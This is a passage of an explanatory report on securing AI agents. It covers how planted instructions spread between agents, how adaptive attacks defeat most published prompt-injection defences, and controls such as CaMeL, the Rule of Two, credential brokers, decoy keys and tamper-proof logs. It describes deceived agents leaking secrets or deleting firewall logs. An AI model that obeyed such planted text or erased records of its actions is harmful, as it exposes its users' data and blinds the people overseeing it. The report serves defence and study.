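Zhang and colleagues also simulated 40,000 agents whose owners sometimes clean infected ones. When owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, about 95% of a population running the most resistant model stayed infected. When owners cleaned half, between 37% and 58% stayed infected, depending on the model. Cleaning alone did not prevent a large outbreak at the rates tested, but the study's conclusion that it cannot do so is too broad. By the study's equations, the infection would die out if owners cleaned more than two-thirds of infected agents per round for the most resistant model, or about four-fifths for the least resistant. Whether owners could manage this depends on the length of a round, which might be minutes in a busy chat channel.

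*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) comes closer to measuring R directly. Its simulated assistants could exchange text only through documents their users shared. The early reproduction number was between 1.3 and 2.1, which the paper treats as a rough indication because there were only three runs per model. In larger simulations, the instructions reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The researchers had tuned the instructions separately for each model, and the main version worked only if assistants could send documents to an outside service.

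The difference between these estimates compounds with each round. If each infected agent passed the text on for only one round, in an unlimited population, one infection would lead to about four new infections in the fifth round with an R of 1.3, and about 1,300 with an R of 4.2. Both papers used test networks, so their results don't establish R for a real company. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* argues that R has to be estimated for each deployment, because repeated contacts, shared causes and limits on what agents may do all shift the threshold.

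### Attackers choose their path

These calculations treat the attacker's choice of route as random. Suppose a company has ten routes to a secret, nine of which work 0.1% of the time and one 20% of the time. The average is about 2%, but an attacker who finds the weak route succeeds 20% of the time. Strengthening the other nine would hardly reduce the risk.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that how well a safeguard works can depend heavily on the attack. Their best safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. Another safeguard, which read the model's internal activity, was very good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones but blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted. The actions in Yang's study came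 from fixed collections and nobody adapted them to the controls, so the near-independence of rules and models may not hold against an attacker who looks for actions that both miss.

### Rates that nobody knows

The measured rates at which agents followed planted instructions ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and set-up, and companies have even less information about the later steps. If each of the four probabilities behind the 0.6% could be half or double its stated value (capped at 1), the chain's probability could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 8%.

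Comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of total risk. The broad permission makes the chain six times as likely whether the model obeys planted text 10% of the time or 1%, as long as the permission doesn't affect the first two steps. A company can therefore decide the permission is a bad idea without knowing how often anyone will attack the system.

### Reports mostly describe chains that succeeded

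Incident reports can't easily supply the missing rates. With the narrow permission, the agent would obey in an average of 100 out of 1,000 attempts. In 50 of those it would also have a secret in reach, in 30 of those 50 the secret would get out, and in six of those 30 nobody would notice for a day. If only those six became public, every report would describe four failures, and none would mention the 900 attempts in which the model ignored the injected text. A reader relying on the reports would conclude that the model had no resistance to prompt injection.

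The same selection can make independent failures look linked. In this example, all four failures would appear together in every published case even if they were independent, because only cases with all four get published. This is another reason not to infer cascades from the many records in *The Agent Incident Registry* that carry more than one code. The accounts of Cline, METR and Hugging Face are better evidence because they explain how one failure made the next possible, but they can't show how often the same first failure led to no others.

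Reports also leave out thefts that nobody has discovered, so the public record has too few of the attacks that controls stopped and of the best-hidden ones. Experiments such as Yang's avoid both gaps by counting every case, including those the controls caught. But researchers wrote the cases, and real attackers may try something else.

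## Which controls break the chain

A company can assess how well each of its controls would work after something else has failed, even without knowing how often it will be attacked. Three failures matter most: planted text has altered the model's behavior, an attacker has a stolen credential, or the log has no entry for what happened. The table shows whether each of the main controls would still limit the damage after each failure. "Yes" does not mean that the control would prevent all of it.

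| Control | The model is deceived | A credential is stolen | The log is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or instructions to resist planted text | No | No | Yes |
| A separate detector for planted text | Sometimes, but the same text may fool both | No | Yes |
| A person who approves risky actions | Sometimes, if the request looks wrong | No | Yes |
| Fixed plans and data rules outside the model | Yes, except for misuse that fits the plan | No, if the thief bypasses the agent | Yes |
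| The Rule of Two (no agent has all three risky powers) | Yes, against the worst outcomes | No, if the thief bypasses the agent | Yes |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A broker that hides secrets from the model | Yes against theft, no against misuse | No, once a secret has leaked elsewhere | Yes |
| Publishing only from a verified build | Yes, unless the text changes the build | Yes | Yes |
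| A separate identity for each agent | Yes | Partly, because the thief appears as the agent | No |
| Logs that the agent can't alter | Yes | Yes, unless the credential controls the log | No |
| Spending and rate alerts | Only if use becomes unusual | Only if use becomes unusual | Yes, if the provider does the counting |
| Decoy credentials | Only if the agent tries one | Only if the thief tries one | Yes |
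| Automatic stops | Yes, if something triggers them | Only if they also revoke access | Only if another signal triggers them |

Narrow, short-lived credentials are the only general control with a plain yes in every column. Publishing from a verified build comes close, but it protects only releases. Most of these ratings are inferred from how the controls work. Researchers have measured the first few controls in detail but have hardly measured the later ones.

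### Resisting planted text

The most direct control is a model that ignores planted instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences add or reword instructions, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks, and the rest address prompt injection.

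The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt, and for each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. In their automated attacks, a program generated texts, scored how close each came to working, and wrote new versions of the best ones. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

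Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to defeat them. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time against one who did.

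These conditions favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and could see how confident a detector was. A stranger filing bug reports would usually see only the public reply. The rates therefore show whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through, not how often a single text works. However, human contestants with limited feedback together succeeded on every case in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

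Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist planted instructions, but how often attacks on it succeed depends heavily on the test. The success rate was about 2% on AgentDojo's fixed cases, 9% on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, and 96% with Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.

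Newer results are better for controls that work outside the model. *Kairos* (October 2026) describes a defence that enforces its rules at the system boundary. Attacks optimised against it with *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. In the main comparison in *Kairos*, defences that only change the prompt lowered attack success by at most 10.2 percentage points. Kairos's developers ran these tests themselves. Even at a success rate of 8.8%, an attacker who can try repeatedly still has a good chance of getting through.

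### Limiting what a deceived model can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) assumes that planted text will sometimes deceive the model. It proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences, and it describes six ways to build an agent around this principle.

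| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that document misclassified |
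| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which a second model without tools reads | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the input before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

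With the dual-model pattern, a model without tools would read each report at the bug-report company and fill in fixed fields, such as the affected feature and the version number. The planning model would use these fields to label the report and choose one of the company's existing tests. A stranger could make a report look urgent but couldn't get their own command to run. But the assistant could no longer follow a stranger's steps to reproduce a new fault, which is a large part of its job. The company could have it try those steps on a separate machine with no secrets and no network connection.

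CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is the most developed version of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a 3 p.m. meeting. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second model, which reads the channel but has no tools. Text planted in the channel can't add a step because the program is already written, but it can still make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's.

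The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against rules the company has written as code. One rule might forbid sending private data to an address taken from an untrusted message. The rule works however persuasive the planted text is, because no language model makes the decision.

CaMeL's protection depends on its rules. A company that let the assistant write to any address found in a channel would still leak data. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes in an attacker's text. Nikolaou and colleagues add that its rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole run, such as closing every security ticket the agent opens. Their extension checks the complete plan before anything runs, but it sometimes rejects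 a safe plan.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a different system that also enforces limits outside the model. The researchers inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 14 (78%) used the same kind of action as the user's own task. A rule about kinds of action doesn't block such attacks, because an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email.

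### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL makes agents more secure, but they complete far fewer ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on AgentDojo. Without a defense, the agent completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks, and 30.7% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results for CaMeL, with none of 629 attacks succeeding and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed. Both papers promote rival designs, so their comparisons may be biased against CaMeL.

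The drawback may come partly from the set-up. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks didn't include output formats. The researchers had to add them to get reasonable results, and they regard that as a modest, one-time job.

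CaMeL can also increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted agent used about 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. Adding a check that compared two models' readings of the page raised this to 6.57 times, and the check still did not reliably distinguish a fake cookie notice from a real one.

### The Rule of Two

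Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, which a developer can apply without special software. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three powers:

- processing untrustworthy input
- reaching sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not run by itself. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions but widened the last one to include any change the agent makes, such as deleting files.

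The bug-report assistant needs the first and third powers, so it has to work without secrets or private data. In theory, Cline's issue-sorting agent came fairly close to this, but it could reach the publishing tokens through the shared cache.

Many useful agents seem to need all three powers at once. A personal assistant, for example, reads strangers' email, searches private messages and sends replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background jobs where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. *AgentDyn* supports this view. Defences that left a GPT-4o agent fairly useful on AgentDojo made it much less useful on AgentDyn's changeable tasks.

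A company can limit an agent's powers without removing them. For example, an email assistant might send messages freely to people the user already trusts but ask before writing to anyone else. A company can also keep an agent from using certain powers at the same time. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first and open internal systems only after the harness has switched off its outward communication for the rest of the session. Planted text from the web might still distort the agent's work, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

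Human approval is a weaker control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Approval probably works best when reserved for rare, serious actions.

Newer controls also reduce task completion less than earlier ones did. With *Kairos*, the agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed 59 of 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. The loss is still large during attacks, however. When planted text was present, the agent completed 37.1% of the users' tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without a defence.

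Together, the replies are good enough for agents with one job, such as sorting bug reports, but not for an assistant that is supposed to do anything its owner asks, using any source it finds.

By October 2026, research on CaMeL still appeared to consist of proposals and benchmark tests, with no published account of a company running it in production. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests changes that enterprises would need, including a replacement for CaMeL's restricted form of Python, which is difficult to analyse in advance. Simpler versions of the idea are in use, such as the list of permitted commands in Google's Gemini CLI and the separate stages in OpenAI's coding workflow. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness that treats every action from the model as a proposal until the host program authorises it, though the paper claims no formal guarantees. Some products are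 moving the other way, as Claude Code did with its auto mode.

### Limiting what a thief can use

Rules in the harness stop helping once a thief uses a stolen credential from another computer, so the credential itself needs limits.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials. When a person starts a task, the system should issue a token tied to that person, the agent and the purpose. The harness then exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a particular service. At the bug-report company, one of these might permit only comments on a single report for ten minutes, so someone who stole it could post unwanted comments there but do nothing else.

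A token that lasts an hour has half an hour left on average if a thief takes it at a random moment. But if the thief controls the agent's machine, the agent will keep requesting fresh tokens and the thief can keep taking them. Short lifetimes therefore limit the damage only after the thief loses control of the machine.

Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand give similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend that credentials expire when a job is complete, that agents prove their identity again before every privileged call, and that no agent be able to change its own privileges.

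#### Keeping secrets away from the model

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and uses them for the agent. To post a comment, the bug-report assistant sends the text to the broker. The broker checks the request, attaches the key, contacts the service and returns only the result. Planted text can't make the model reveal a key that never enters its input and isn't on its machine. A broker would have prevented the leak in Guan's demonstration.

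The broker can become a confused deputy. A prompt-injected model can't steal the key, but it can send the broker requests that use it, so the broker has to restrict each agent to particular services and actions. It also has to keep secrets out of the responses it returns. OpenAI notes that a broker can stop issuing credentials during an incident, but responders still have to deal with the tokens it has already issued.

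#### Publishing from a verified build

Software releases allow a stronger remedy called trusted publishing, which removes the need for a publishing key. The company registers one repository and one build job with the package registry. For each release, the registry checks a signed statement from that job and grants permission for that release only. If the company also disables publishing with tokens, a thief can't publish with a developer's old token. Cline had adopted trusted publishing but had not disabled publishing with tokens.

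Anyone installing a package can also refuse versions that lack a provenance attestation, but this protects only those who check. Neither measure detects malicious code that is already in the repository, as it was in the attack on Amazon's extension.

#### Testing that a revoked token is dead

A deletion message or an empty credential list doesn't prove that a credential has been revoked, as Cline's surviving token shows. Before destroying the last copy of the old credential, a team should send a harmless request with it and confirm that the service refuses it. The team must also repeat this test for any longer-lived token that can be used to get replacements.

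After one service refuses a compromised credential, others may still accept it because some systems remember an earlier decision. The Australian-led guidance describes a support agent that keeps relying on stored permission checks after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The team should therefore test every service that accepted the credential.

An emergency procedure has to both stop the agent and revoke its access. OpenAI's guide explains that ending a task may leave a token working in another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

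### Making failure visible

A log is more useful when each agent has its own identity. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving every agent separate cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing to serve any agent or key that isn't on it. Staff should compare the register with the agents that are running. A thief with the bug-report assistant's key would still appear in the log as the assistant, but the assistant's normal work is so limited that unusual actions would stand out.

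The program that performs an action should also log it, so that a deceived agent can't leave the action out of the record. In an example from the same guidance, someone asks an agent that installs updates to also clean up the firewall logs, and it does so because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review every request to delete one. The account that administers the log also has to be separate from the systems being logged, in line with OpenAI's lesson about independent controls.

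OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect:

- who started the task, and which agent carried it out
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content removed or reduced
- the action and its destination
- any approvals or refusals
- the result and its real effect

The list reflects the privacy problem with full transcripts, and most of it fits in a short structured record.

#### Alerts that don't depend on the company's log

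Spending and rate alerts can catch misuse that the company's own log missed, because the provider counts a key's usage no matter who uses it. Each key needs its own normal range, since an ordinary day's usage for a research team could indicate an emergency for a website chat tool.

A spending limit is stronger than an alert, which only works if someone reads it. A cap of $5,000 a day would have held METR's three-week loss to about $105,000 instead of $600,000. But METR couldn't set a limit on that type of key at the time, and a cap that low might have interrupted its own evaluations.

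Neither measure catches a careful thief. Cline's stolen token may have sat unused for weeks, and copying a customer database can take very few requests.

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but that no legitimate program uses. The company leaves it where a thief would search, such as a settings file or an old support ticket, and receives an alert if anyone tries it. The alert comes from the service that checks the key, so it doesn't depend on any log of the original theft. Automated attacks are especially likely to trigger the alert because systems like Recon test stolen keys in bulk. A thief who has already found the right key may never try the decoy. An AI agent doing legitimate work might also try the decoy if it finds it, so the company has to investigate before assuming an attack.

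#### Automatic stops

Attacks that take a few hours leave little time for people to respond. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI would automate only responses that have a narrow effect and that staff have approved in advance, and would leave serious or ambiguous cases to people.

The mechanism that stops the agent has to work from outside it, or a deceived model could prevent the stop. Attackers could also trigger the stop deliberately. If suspicious text in a bug report shuts down the assistant, anyone who can file a report can shut it down. Pausing work on that one report and revoking only the credentials issued for it would prevent most of this disruption.

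### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company has 500 keys, and its alert wrongly flags 1% of them each day. It will receive about 150 false alerts in a 30-day month. If one real theft occurs in that month and the alert catches 90% of thefts, only about one alert in 170 is real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all takes about 38 hours a month. After a few weeks, staff may well start to dismiss the alerts, as METR's staff did with odd errors.

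Decoys do much better on this measure. If one theft occurs each month, half the thieves try a decoy, and an employee sets one off by accident every two months, then half the decoy alerts are real. The company could reasonably revoke credentials automatically when a decoy is set off and send the noisier alerts to a person.

False alarms from preventive controls reduce how much work an agent completes. *CT0* (2026) tested guards on an agent with 32 ordinary tasks and 64 cases of planted text. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the ordinary tasks, and 16 attacks succeeded. With one guard model, only 4 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed set of text patterns stopped every attack, but when planted text was present, the agent finished only 18 of the 64 users' tasks, compared with 42 without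 a guard. The test used only two fixed attacks, so it measures the loss of completed work better than it measures protection.

Over-blocking can also create a security problem. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult push people towards tools with less oversight, as happened in NordLayer's second case.

### Official guidance and logging law

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. Besides the measures on credentials and logs, the agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, expand the agents' access gradually, and keep people responsible for actions that are hard to reverse. The advice is voluntary. It would exclude many current uses, because an agent that can publish software or read customer records isn't doing low-risk work.

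The guidance covers nearly every control in the table but gives little help in choosing between them. For example, it recommends redundant agents that check one another's outputs, but doesn't say how much protection is lost when those agents share a model. Yang's measurements suggest the loss can be large. The agencies also want companies to monitor agents' internal reasoning as well as their actions, though they acknowledge the resulting logs are huge and repetitive. They suggest storage-efficient logging, which saves space, but staff would still need time to read the logs.

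The NCSC's own summary of the guidance is stricter in tone. DIGIT quotes its conclusion that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. In August the NCSC followed with practical advice for people who build and run these systems. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to trace each action to a specific system or user, and to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. ASD (2026), the parent body of the Australian centre, had also called in July for ways to interrupt or halt agents.

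The European Union's AI Act legally requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties now apply from December 2027.

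The bug-report assistant would probably fall outside these rules, as would most coding agents, even though a stolen release key can harm thousands of people. Article 12 requires the systems it covers to keep logs, but it doesn't require alerts or specify that the agent must be unable to alter the logs. A company could therefore meet the logging duty and still not learn of a theft until months later. Six months of logs may also be too little for an agent with long-term memory.
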